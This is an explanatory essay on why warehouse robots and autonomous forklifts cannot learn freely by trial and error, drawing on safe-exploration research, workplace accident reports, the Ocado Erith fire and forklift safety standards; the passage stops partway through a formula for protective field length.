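# Limits on trial and error for warehouse robots and autonomous forklifts

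## Why a robot cannot practise as freely as a program

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical score for the result of each action and coming to favour actions that score well. Much of the method was developed on games and simulators, where a failed attempt uses only a moment of computing time. Warehouse work seems well suited to it because robots there repeat the same few jobs thousands of times a day, with small variations that are tedious to write rules for. But a driverless forklift can weigh several tonnes with its load, and at least one person has died under one. Engineers have worked since at least 2008 on how much of its work a robot should learn by failing and where the failing should happen, and they have not settled the question.

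### A forklift learns to enter a pallet

A pallet is a flat platform with openings along its edge for a forklift's two forks. *Heterogeneous Multi-Expert Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Goal Tasks in Autonomous Forklifts* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the full job as driving past moving obstacles, finding the cargo, picking it up and stacking it accurately to within centimetres. Getting the forks into the openings is a small part of this job, but it is enough to show how the method works.

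A forklift's *state* is what it senses at a given moment. In *Visual-Based Forklift Learning System Enabling Zero-Shot Sim2Real Without Real-World Data* (2024), the state consists of velocity and images from a camera on each side, because human drivers lean out to check the forks against the pallet. An *action* is a command, such as a steering angle and a speed. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns the state into an action, and a *trial* runs from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The *reward* is the score, which engineers must find a way to measure. The construction-site forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) has a laser sensor on its forks that signals a successful insertion. That signal could serve as a reward of 1, with 0 for everything else.

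Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over a trial, with later rewards counting for less: $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot makes one decision a second and an insertion earns a reward of 1, then an insertion after 60 seconds scores about 0.55 and one after 180 seconds about 0.16, so training favours quick entries. Driving a fork through a crate of bottles scores 0, the same as a harmless miss, unless an engineer adds a penalty for broken goods. That penalty changes the policy only after a trial has incurred it.

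At the start the policy is no better than chance. To improve it, the program must sometimes try actions whose results it does not yet know, which is called *exploration*. The simplest scheme picks a random action with some fixed probability and otherwise takes the best action found so far. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) used this scheme to teach a four-legged, 1.2-kilogram robot to walk, training on the real machine with about a quarter of its choices made at random. At that rate, a forklift that decides once a second would make about 45 random choices in a three-minute approach.

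### Why exploration includes bad actions

Before its first trial, a robot has no data to distinguish an approach angle that saves ten seconds from one that knocks the pallet off its stack. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) points out that a robot exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before that state can be labelled undesirable. The paper's method starts with a safe but mediocre controller and adds small random disturbances to its actions. The robot doesn't improve without these disturbances, but making them larger to find better routes also raises the risk of damage.

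A robot can learn from others' experience that hitting a rack causes damage, without hitting one itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers. The person can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Engineers can supply such knowledge to a robot as rules, a simulator, or demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task through the robot.

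The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from states that its designers know to be safe and infers whether neighbouring, unvisited states are safe too. It assumes, roughly, that the level of danger does not change abruptly from one state to the next. For a forklift, that assumption looks weakest when it matters most, as the forks approach a pallet, because a couple of centimetres can determine whether a fork enters the opening or hits the goods.

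Suppose a learning agent has to find everything out for itself and is guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any environment whose rules a computer could run. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer reach its own destruction. The agent can never rule out that repeating some odd sequence of actions once more would unlock the maximum reward for ever, because that happens in one of those environments, which has looked identical to the real one so far. It therefore has to keep trying every sequence. If one sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

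The proof assumes that the real world does not offer near-perfect reward for ever, which is certainly true of a warehouse. The theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to be optimal in every computable world. No forklift needs that guarantee, so a designer can drop it and avoid the theorem's conclusion, but someone must then decide what the machine leaves untried. Cohen and colleagues give that decision to a mentor, a person or trusted program that picks the exploratory actions. Their agent comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, and the share of decisions it hands over falls towards zero.

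### What changes when the trials are real

A simulator can run many copies of a robot at once, as fast as the computer allows. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) points out that physical movements cannot be sped up this way, so the only way to practise faster on hardware is to add robots, which then need maintenance. This slows training because learning usually needs millions of interactions, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025). In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) also call reinforcement learning that uses no model of the machine's physics "data hungry". They credit its recent successes to synthetic data and massively parallel computing.

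Lupu and colleagues made fifteen learning runs of 80 minutes with the walking robot on real hardware, 20 hours in all. In simulation they trained 2,304 policies, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, or almost three and a half years of robot time in total. Yet the real robots learned to walk within about an hour, in tens of thousands of decisions, so learning does not always take millions. The conditions were favourable, though, because the robot got a score at every step instead of once at the end, and its designers had given it oversized motors to withstand rough use.

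After a trial in a warehouse, a person must restack the pallet and return the truck to its starting point, whereas a simulator resets by overwriting a few numbers. According to *Leave no Trace* (2017), the bottleneck in many real tasks is that data collection stops while the robot waits to be reset. Engineers can try to do without resets, but *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that this makes learning harder, and much harder when the robot works from camera images, as a forklift may well have to. Lupu and colleagues chose a back-and-forth walking task partly so that nobody would have to carry the robot back to the start, but they still had to stop occasionally to untangle it from its cables. Random movement also wears out a robot's parts.

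Restarting a program also undoes every mistake, but restarting a robot does not. Most theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, meaning that a learner can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as a world where any mistake "can be forgiven eventually", and object that most physical systems would break before exploration made any progress. A helicopter cannot undo a crash, and a forklift cannot undo toppling a rack, which may also injure people working nearby.

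Experiments rarely include bystanders. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for reducing falls during training and tests it only in simulation, avoiding any trials that could affect bystanders. This is proper research conduct, but it leaves the risk to bystanders, the most important one in a warehouse, unmeasured.

The last difference, unlike the others, favours learning in the real workplace. A real workplace changes while the robot learns, and so does the robot. The walking robot wore holes in its feet and ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which altered its grip. In a warehouse, the changes might be a wet loading bay or a new supplier's pallets. A simulator contains only the changes that somebody thought to put in, and this is the best argument for letting a robot learn where it works. Lupu and colleagues make that argument, and their results give it some support. When they moved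 ten simulated policies onto the real robot, all ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation came sixth in reality. In earlier experiments, policies had earned high simulated rewards by jittering the feet very fast, which moved the simulated body forward but not the real one. Engineers use the term "simulation gap" for the difference between how a simulator responds to an action and how the real world does.

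### The cost of 10,000 insertions

In an invented example, a forklift needs 10,000 attempts to learn to enter a pallet. Each attempt takes three minutes including the reset, 20% of attempts fail, and 1% of failures damage something. At one decision a second, the forklift makes 1.8 million decisions, which is within the range the 2025 review gives for ordinary algorithms.

One real forklift would need 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break, to make 10,000 attempts. It would fail 2,000 times and do damage 20 times, or once every 25 hours on average. Ten forklifts working at once would finish in 50 hours but still do damage 20 times, because damage depends on the number of attempts. A thousand simulated forklifts running at normal speed would make ten attempts each, finish in half an hour and cause no real damage.

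The count is crude. A beginner fails far more than 20% of the time, so the damage would be concentrated in the first days. The count also treats a splintered board and a crushed foot as the same event, though a site might accept twenty splintered boards and no crushed feet. It is still useful for comparing improvements. Halving the time per attempt would save 250 hours but prevent no damage, while replacing real trials with simulated ones, or keeping failures harmless, would reduce the 20 harmful events.

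### How safe exploration became a research problem

Operators of industrial plants faced this problem before warehouse operators did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) records proposals for making learned policies cautious dating back to the 1990s. Much of that work changed the program's objective but did not address how the program should act while it was still learning. In 2008 a group at Siemens addressed that question for gas turbines. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defined the task as gathering enough experience to find a good policy without ever causing a damaging event.

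Their simplified turbine model also shows why a penalty for damage is a poor warning. More fuel gives more power, but above a certain level it makes a humming in the combustion chamber grow from step to step. Any reward below −1 counts as damage. With fuel at 0.9 of the maximum and humming at 3 on the model's scale, the reward is still high, at 2.9, but damage is already unavoidable. Even if the fuel is cut as fast as the controls allow, the model's equations give a reward of −3.6 on the third step. A forklift has similar states. A load raised on forks that are only partly inserted may not shift until the truck brakes.

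Hans and colleagues concluded that a safe explorer needs an estimate of how dangerous each action is and a second controller that can lead the plant back to safety. Designers can hardly specify the estimate beforehand, so it must mostly be learned from data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought safe exploration into the wider discussion of AI risk in 2016 and called it arguably the most studied problem on its list. It remains unsolved ten years later. Wendl, As and colleagues write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that methods with proven guarantees often struggle with complex tasks, while those that can handle such tasks typically fail to keep the robot safe as it learns.

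### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

All of this concerns damage during learning, but a finished policy can also do damage. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes safe exploration, during learning, from safe execution, afterwards. Achieving one does not ensure the other. The method in *SafeExplorer* makes training safer but does not change the range of behaviour available to the finished policy. Conversely, a forklift trained in a simulator could damage nothing while learning and still drop a load once it starts work.

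Suppose, extending the invented example, that the finished policy fails in 1% of insertions and that 1% of those failures do damage. A site with 1,000 insertions a day then has a damaging event every ten days, and after 200 days it has had as many as the whole training on real hardware would have caused. A frozen policy, one that no longer changes once the robot is in service, keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate. If learning on the job could halve the failures, it would prevent about 18 damaging events a year. That is a serious argument for it, but the gain has to be weighed against any damage the exploration itself causes, which nobody can assume is small when a robot works among people.

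### Three kinds of restriction

When a company or a regulator talks about limiting trial and error, it may mean limiting where a robot learns, which actions the robot may try, or which parts of the machine may learn. A robot can be subject to any one of these limits without the others, though people often confuse them.

Limits on where a robot may practise confine its failures to places where they do little harm, such as a simulator or a fenced-off hall. The robot can also practise in a learned model that predicts what its cameras would see next. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses such predicted sequences to train a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and so avoids risky exploration in the real world. In all these settings the program may try anything, however violent. The weak point is the simulation gap, the difference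 between simulated and real conditions.

Limits on actions let the robot learn in the real world but block some of what it would otherwise try. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) add a layer after the policy that corrects each command before the machine carries it out. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules for the same purpose. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A busy warehouse may not meet these conditions. A list of forbidden actions can also be inadequate because, as Moldovan and Abbeel showed, safety may depend on how often a robot enters a state and what it does next. For example, a forklift might be able to drive over a cracked floor plate once without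 harm, but not all day.

Wendl and colleagues judge an action by what could follow it. Their program adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if a cautious older policy took over after the next action. When the total reaches a set budget, the cautious policy takes over. They prove that the robot stays within the budget with high probability throughout learning, provided that it starts with a safe older policy. The budget limits only expected harm, so accidents can still happen.

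Engineers can limit which parts of a robot's control system learning may change. They might let a forklift learn how to line up its forks but not let it alter its protective stop, the automatic halt triggered when sensors detect a person or obstacle in a set zone. They can also forbid all changes while the forklift is in service, which is called a frozen policy. *SafeExplorer* assumes this division, and its method does not replace emergency stops, hardware safety mechanisms or human supervision. A fixed stop still works when the learned part does something nobody foresaw, while simulators and lists of forbidden actions cannot guarantee protection in that case. But the stop guards only against dangers its sensors cover, and a badly seated load that slides off at full height may never cross the zone they monitor.

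## A death under a driverless forklift and a fire among warehouse robots

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a man at a water-bottling plant in Washington State, probably while he was crouching outside the area its sensors covered. The forklift had already made a protective stop, and he died when it started again. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries describes the accident in *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a short report based on preliminary data. The investigators had to infer some of what happened because the colleague who found the man arrived after the forks had come down.

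### The restart at the bottling plant

The plant's forklifts navigated by lasers and by reflectors placed around the warehouse. They carried plastic-wrapped pallets of bottles, and long strips of the wrapping often tore off and stuck to the forks. When a strip hung into the sensors' field, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the strip. Other employees said this happened frequently.

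The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger the emergency stop before they cleared an obstacle. A forklift in emergency stop stayed still until someone reset it by hand. Unless someone triggered the stop, the forklift resumed its task as soon as the sensors' field was clear. The slideshow version from the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries shows that each side of the vehicle had a stop button and a pull rope.

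On 9 December an alarm sounded. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator, who had worked at the plant for about a year, bent or knelt under the forklift's raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic without first triggering the emergency stop. Once the plastic was out of the way, the forklift resumed operating, and its forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. A colleague who had heard noises over the radio saw him slumped over the forklift, which began to move again before the colleague could reach the emergency stop. The man had severe injuries to his chest and jaw, and he died.

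The forklift had stopped because its sensors detected a strip of plastic, but they did not detect the man removing it. The forklift could restart as soon as the sensors' field was clear, so removing the plastic allowed it to move while he was under the forks. The protective stop could not have helped him, however well engineers had specified and tested it, because it did not monitor the area under the forks, which was the most dangerous place to stand.

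The investigators recommended that employers write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures and train workers in the particular hazards of these vehicles, with refresher courses and spot checks. State rules already prohibited employers from letting anyone stand under the raised part of a forklift, and a sticker on the vehicle warned against it. After the death, the company trained its staff to use the emergency stop and to cut strips away with a long-handled snipping tool.

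The tool is probably the most useful of these measures, because it keeps people out from under the forks even when they forget the emergency stop. But all of the measures change what workers do and leave the automatic restart in place. The man would very likely have survived if the forklift had needed a manual reset after every stop. However, it would also have stood idle each time a strip of plastic set off the alarm, until somebody walked over to reset it.

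### Other people who stepped in

Investigators reached a firmer conclusion about design after an accident in British Columbia almost three years earlier. WorkSafeBC's *Worker seriously injured when struck by automated forklift* (2013), from the province's workplace safety agency, describes the accident at a plant that made concrete patio slabs. An alarm indicated that some stacked trays were out of line. A worker walked through an alarmed gate into the fenced area and corrected the alignment. He was still inside when an automated forklift arrived with a stack of slabs from the kiln and struck him, causing serious crushing injuries.

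He had broken the plant's safety procedures, which WorkSafeBC lists as a factor. It also found that workers could easily ignore the procedures and that nobody could recall anyone being disciplined for it. WorkSafeBC thought an adequate control would have been something like an interlock, which shuts the machinery down when a gate opens and so protects even someone who forgets the procedures. But an interlock needs a fence and a gate, and an aisle that people and forklifts share has neither.

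There is much less evidence about a death at a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois. According to *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise*, a column from the early 2010s in the trade magazine MHL News, an employee was found pinned between a laser-guided vehicle and a metal rack. The employee's job was to oversee the site's automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which are driverless. The columnist was certain that proper procedures would have prevented the death. His column is good evidence that the death happened but weak evidence of its cause, because he wrote it within days, while the police and OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, were still investigating.

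A public register of robot incidents has copied OSHA records of two other injuries. In June 2021 an employee was working on one driverless vehicle when a second one drove up and broke his leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes a woman who was labelling pallets in May 2019 in an area that the vehicle's software had always excluded. Someone changed the software to mark the area as free, and the vehicle then set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet. A co-worker pressed an emergency stop on the vehicle, but the stop failed.

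In at least three of these five accidents, the person had gone to the machine or its work area to fix a problem. Fencing and warning signs rely on people staying away, but a fault gives them a reason to come close.

### How much energy a forklift carries

A moving forklift has kinetic energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. A 4,000-kilogram truck carrying a 1,000-kilogram load at 2 metres a second, a slow jog, has $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5{,}000 \times 2^2 = 10{,}000$ joules. If it hits a steel post and stops within 10 centimetres, the average force is 100,000 newtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, which is why slow driving is an effective precaution against collisions.

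The precaution is less effective when the truck hits something that supports a heavy weight. Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases* describes a collapse at a cold store for meat products in December 2020. The store used turret trucks, which ran automatically inside the aisles but needed a driver to reach them. One truck was being switched from manual to automated operation when it struck a rack upright at 5 miles an hour, or about 2.2 metres a second. The damage set off a chain reaction along 231 feet of racking and brought down much of the 1.5 million pounds of stock. The collapse killed a 33-year-old worker who was retrieving goods under the shelves 200 feet from the impact, and another employee went to hospital.

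A rough calculation shows that nearly all the destructive energy came from the raised stock. The truck only had to break the part that was keeping the stock in place. At that speed, the 5,000-kilogram truck and load of the example would carry about 12,500 joules. The stock weighed about 680,000 kilograms. If it sat 4 metres up on average (an assumed figure), it had about 27 million joules of gravitational potential energy, roughly two thousand times as much.

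The employer later installed bollards and other barriers to protect the racks. It also stopped employees from going under the shelves and moved the retrieval work to aisles where turret trucks may not drive. Unlike the training at the bottling plant, the barriers don't depend on anyone's memory. OSHA fined the employer $13,653, and a settlement reduced the fine to $9,600.

A load on raised forks also stores energy. Lifting 1,000 kilograms by just over one metre stores as much energy as the whole loaded truck has at 2 metres a second. At 6 metres the load holds about 59,000 joules, and if it falls it hits the floor at nearly 11 metres a second. Falling objects were one of the leading causes of the 74 American forklift deaths in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities Involving Forklifts* (2019).

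Low speed alone is therefore not enough to make a forklift's failures harmless. A gentle bump that does almost no damage to an empty pallet could kill someone in another part of the building if the forklift hit a loaded rack instead. At the bottling plant, travelling speed hardly mattered, because the man was trapped between the descending forks and the body of the machine.

### The fire at Erith

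The best-documented case of property damage involved robots much smaller than a forklift. Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses in which wheeled robots drive across the top of a large grid and lift out containers of groceries stored beneath it. On 16 July 2021, three of these robots collided at Ocado's site in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that fifteen engines and around 100 firefighters were sent. They had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than thirteen hours after the first call. About 800 staff had left before the firefighters arrived, and nobody reported any injuries.

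The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimated that the retail business lost about 300,000 orders, worth around £35 million in revenue, in the seven weeks that followed. It put operating losses at about £10 million, with another £10 million for ruined stock, equipment and other extra costs. Insurance would cover roughly half of the total, leaving the company about £10 million worse off. The trading statement says the site was fulfilling orders again within a week, but Ocado Group's annual results for 2021 describe a full closure of two weeks, with limited capacity for the rest of the year.

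The Erith fire could have been much worse. In February 2019 a fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse destroyed the building, the machinery and all the stock, and by the end of 2021 the company had recorded £206.3 million in insurance income from it. Ocado credits the limited damage at Erith to its fire-control measures, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019. The company is judging its own precautions, and the two fires may have differed in other ways, but the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, those measures saved Ocado far more than it lost in the Erith fire.

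According to Ocado Group's summary of an independent report from October 2021, a "highly unusual and unlikely collision" caused the fire. The collision followed from a specific set of circumstances, which Ocado does not describe in the summary. It was the only outcome of its type in the billions of moves that this series of robots had made at Erith. Ocado has since modified the robots and says the same collision could not happen with its newer model.

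Taken at face value, that is a very low failure rate, but the collision still caused a loss of about £20 million before insurance. Testing was very unlikely to find the fault, because if the collision happens once in a billion moves, a trial of a million moves has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. Billions of safe moves are also evidence only about the robots and software that made them. If a fleet keeps learning, its behaviour keeps changing, and engineers have to decide after each change how much of the old record still applies.

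### What the injury figures can and cannot show

Forklifts of all kinds were the source of 84 workplace deaths in the United States in 2024, according to the National Safety Council. That is about one in sixty of the 5,070 workplace deaths in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). *2026 National Forklift Safety Day Statistics* (2026), from MHEDA, a trade association of equipment distributors, gives 67 forklift deaths for 2023. The number therefore rose by a quarter while workplace deaths overall fell. One year's rise may be chance, and a new classification system makes comparisons with years before 2023 unreliable.

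Forklift injuries are far more common than deaths. The National Safety Council counts 25,110 forklift cases in 2023 and 2024 combined that were serious enough to keep people off work, restrict their duties or move them to another job. In 15,460 of these, the person missed at least some work. OSHA's *2024 Annual Report* counts only injuries that led to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. It lists 5,186 such injuries involving forklifts from 2015 to 2024, but the data cover only about half of American workers, and OSHA warns that employers may not report every case.

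None of these totals separates driverless forklifts from ordinary ones. OSHA puts powered forklifts, order pickers and platform trucks under a single code, with or without a driver. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that robots have no standard code, and injury databases hold little detail on how a robot came to hurt someone. Washington State's investigators search written records for keywords to find cases.

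*Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* found 41 deaths through a keyword search of restricted government files. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, which led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet. Compensation claims are of limited help in studying mobile robots, because about three quarters of the claims in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* involved robotic arms. A keyword search also misses accidents with driverless forklifts when the report's author wrote only "forklift".

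Even with a perfect count, calculating a rate would require knowing how many hours driverless forklifts work or how far they travel, and the injury records contain neither figure. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Self-driving forklifts aim to make factories safer* expected automated forklifts to make up more than 2.5% of all industrial trucks by 2025. If that share held in the United States and driverless trucks were as deadly as the rest, they would account for about two of the 84 deaths. Two deaths a year could easily go unnoticed because the category does not record whether there was a driver.

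The same gap makes recent history hard to interpret. There seems to be no public record of a death under a driverless forklift in 2025 or 2026. That is mildly reassuring at best, since the Washington death became widely known only because a state programme chose to investigate it and publish the details.

### Are driverless forklifts safer?

Manufacturers say that autonomous forklifts are safe. *Autonomous forklifts ‘raise the bar on safety’, says Seegrid*, an article in Robotics and Automation News, reports the American maker's claim that its vehicles have driven more than 1.9 million miles with no "personnel safety incidents". The article adds that they "will never strike an obstruction".

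No heavy vehicle can always keep the promise about obstructions. The American safety standard quoted by MHL News requires a driverless truck to stop before it hits an obstruction that its sensors detect ahead, but it also warns that the brakes cannot be expected to do so when a pedestrian steps into the path at the last instant. Suppose a truck travelling at 2 metres a second needs half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres a second every second. It covers one metre before the brakes act and another before it stops, so it would still be at full speed when it reached anyone who stepped out less than a metre ahead.

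A fleet that would average three or more incidents at the ordinary rate has at most a 5% chance of having none. Seegrid's mileage is far too low to meet that standard for deaths. At 84 forklift deaths a year in the United States, 1.9 million miles would produce three only if all the country's forklifts together covered about 53 million miles a year. Even with just 100,000 trucks, that would be about two miles per truck per working day, and the real number of trucks is much higher. Ordinary forklifts would therefore also be expected to cover 1.9 million miles without a death.

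The result is more favourable for injuries. The official figures average about 12,500 cases a year, so Seegrid's record would count as evidence if American forklifts together covered less than about 8 billion miles a year, which is possible. But Seegrid decides what counts as an incident, and its vehicles may drive on easier routes than the average forklift. Miles are also a poor measure of risk because forklifts do much of their most dangerous work while raising or lowering their forks; the man in Washington, for example, died under descending forks.

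OTTO Motors, another maker, says its forklift can help avoid accidents that happen when poorly trained people speed, turn sharply or drive with a raised load, Axios reports. The argument has force, because a program can enforce a speed limit on every trip and a tired driver may not. But the accompanying statistics cover only the dangers of manned forklifts, so they don't show how safe OTTO's forklift is. Removing the driver also removes someone who might have noticed a colleague kneeling under the forks. Driverless forklifts may well be safer overall, but neither company's figures show that they are.

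### What the accidents mean for a machine that learns

As far as the records show, none of these machines was learning when it did harm. The forklift in Washington restarted as described in its manual, and in the 2019 accident a person had edited the software. Ocado attributes the Erith fire to an unusual collision and does not mention learning. The accidents are therefore not evidence that trial and error injures people. A company that wants its forklifts to learn could fairly point out that a machine with fixed behaviour has already killed someone.

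Learning might even have helped at the bottling plant. A forklift trained to recognise loose plastic could have called for a worker with a snipping tool, and one trained to handle pallets more gently might have torn off fewer strips. Either way, people would have had fewer reasons to reach under the forks. Engineers could train both skills through practice away from people or with recorded data.

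Suppose strips of plastic had stopped one forklift five times a day for a year, and workers had cleared them each time without using the emergency stop and without getting hurt. A policy learning when to restart, and rewarded for moving pallets quickly, would have had more than 1,800 examples in which restarting at once brought a good result. Its first example of a bad result would have been the man's death. Trial and error works badly for dangers that are rare and fatal, which is a strong reason not to let the machine learn its own restart rule.

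In the 2019 accident, the woman labelling pallets was working where the vehicle had never gone before, and a software change made her workplace unsafe overnight. A forklift that learned new routes on the job could make similar changes without anybody deciding on them. The obvious remedy is a map of forbidden areas that learning cannot alter. The map would also need protection from careless editing by staff, because the 2019 vehicle had such an exclusion and a person removed it.

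Learning by failure also gives people more reasons to approach the machine. In the hypothetical example with 10,000 insertions, the forklift failed 2,000 times while it learned. If a person has to walk up and reset the pallet after each failure, training creates 2,000 situations like those that led to the accidents in Washington and British Columbia. Training in a fenced hall protects passers-by, but it protects the person who resets the pallets only if opening the gate also stops the truck.

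## The protective stop that is kept separate from learning

On a typical driverless forklift, the protective stop has its own sensor and controller, separate from the software that plans routes and lines up the forks. Engineers separated the two long before anyone proposed letting a forklift learn on the job, because ordinary navigation software has faults too. The separation suits a machine that learns, since the stop works whatever commands the learned policy sends. But the stop protects against only some of the ways a forklift can hurt people, and hard braking can itself make a load fall.

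### What the standards cover

The main international standard for these machines is ISO 3691-4, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2020. The current edition is ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023). A "virtual bumper", the standard's term for a contactless sensor with one or more detection zones, often triggers the protective stop. Its signal can halt the truck or change its speed or path. The standard sets requirements and tests for detecting people in the truck's path. It also covers braking, stability and the detection of excessive speed. It defines speed as that of the fastest-moving point of the truck and its load, which can be a swinging fork tip.

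Safety depends partly on the building. A *restricted zone* is an enclosed space that keeps out unauthorised people, and a *confined zone* keeps out everybody. A fenced hall where a forklift practises alone would be a confined zone until somebody walked in to reset a pallet. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of some workplaces, including freezers, areas open to the public and sites that handle molten metal or acids.

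ISO defines an automatic restart as one that happens without outside input after the conditions that stopped the truck have cleared. The forklift in Washington State restarted this way while a man was under its forks. The standard's safety requirements include avoiding automatic restarts. In a forklift that learns, the restart needs as much protection as the stop, because the stop can't protect people if the learned policy can cancel it.

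The American counterpart, B56.5, dates from 1978. The latest edition is the *Safety Standard for Driverless, Automatic Guided Industrial Vehicles* (2024), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It has separate parts for the vehicles' users and suppliers, and it also applies to manned forklifts converted to run without a driver. The revision was light; ANSI mentions deleted glossary terms and the removal of the word "mandatory" from the appendices. The new edition took effect on 16 December 2025, according to *ANSI/ITSDF B56.5-2024 AGV Safety Standard Is in Effect*, an article by CasterHQ, which sells industrial wheels.

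### How reliable the stop has to be

The protective stop is a *safety function*, a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. ISO 3691-4 sets reliability requirements for such functions, including person detection and braking, as the safety-equipment maker Pilz explains in *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023). The standard defines these requirements in terms of *performance levels*, which come from ISO 13849-1, a general machinery standard.

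The levels run from a to e and limit how often a function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work if someone needed it. The limit ranges from once in 10,000 hours of operation at level a to less than once in ten million hours at level e. Safety laser scanners for vehicles commonly meet level d, which lies between one failure in a million hours and one in ten million. At that level, a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year would have between 0.5 and 5 dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because someone would also have to be in the truck's way before the fault was found.

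Designers reach the higher levels mainly by duplicating the circuit and having each copy check the other. They can then calculate the overall failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts and the chance that the checks catch a fault.

A performance level describes how reliably a function does what its designers specified, not whether they specified enough. The stop in Washington could have met level e without covering the space under the forks.

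### From the laser to the brake

A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light from a spinning mirror and times the reflections. A reflection that returns after 20 nanoseconds came from an object 3 metres away. Many times a second, the scanner measures the outline of everything in one flat slice of its surroundings and compares it with a stored shape called the *protective field*. When something lies inside the field, the scanner switches off its output signal. The signal also goes off if the scanner loses power or detects an internal fault, or if the cable breaks.

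A safety controller receives the signal, usually over two separate wires so that damage to one cannot keep it from detecting a stop. When either signal disappears, the controller cuts power to the drive motors and the brake. Without current to hold the brake off, springs press it on. B56.5 requires an emergency brake of this general kind, which engages mechanically and needs outside power to release, according to Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) in *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods*.

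The navigation software sits outside this chain. It requests a speed from the motors, but they turn only if the safety controller also permits movement. The software can therefore keep the truck still when the controller would let it drive, but it has no connection that could hold the brake off. This holds whether a programmer wrote the software or a learning algorithm trained it. Bostelman and colleagues, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), connected their vehicle's scanner directly to the amplifiers that power its motors, an arrangement they describe as typical of industrial vehicles. After an emergency stop, the vehicle could not drive again until it received an electrical reset from a separate wireless safety system.

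The weak point is the choice of protective field. A truck needs a long field at high speed and a short one at low speed so it can turn in narrow aisles, so scanners store several. For example, the scanner on the seat factory vehicle in *Implementation of Automated Guided Vehicles for the Automation of Selected Processes* has four configurable zones. If the navigation software chose the field, an error could shrink it while the truck was moving fast. The safety controller therefore has to measure the speed with its own sensors and choose the field itself, or at least reject one that is too short.

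Picking up a pallet is harder to handle because the forklift has to drive right up to an object that its scanner would normally treat as an obstacle, so the field on that side must be shortened or switched off. ISO gives load transfer areas as an example of where people can be exposed to a hazard. Fork entry is also the manoeuvre that a company would most like a forklift to improve by practice, so the policy would explore most where the stop gives the least protection. A sensible design would shorten the field only at fixed places on a map that learning cannot alter, and only while the forklift is moving very slowly.

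### How far ahead the scanner must look

The protective field has to reach at least as far as the truck travels before it comes to rest:

$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

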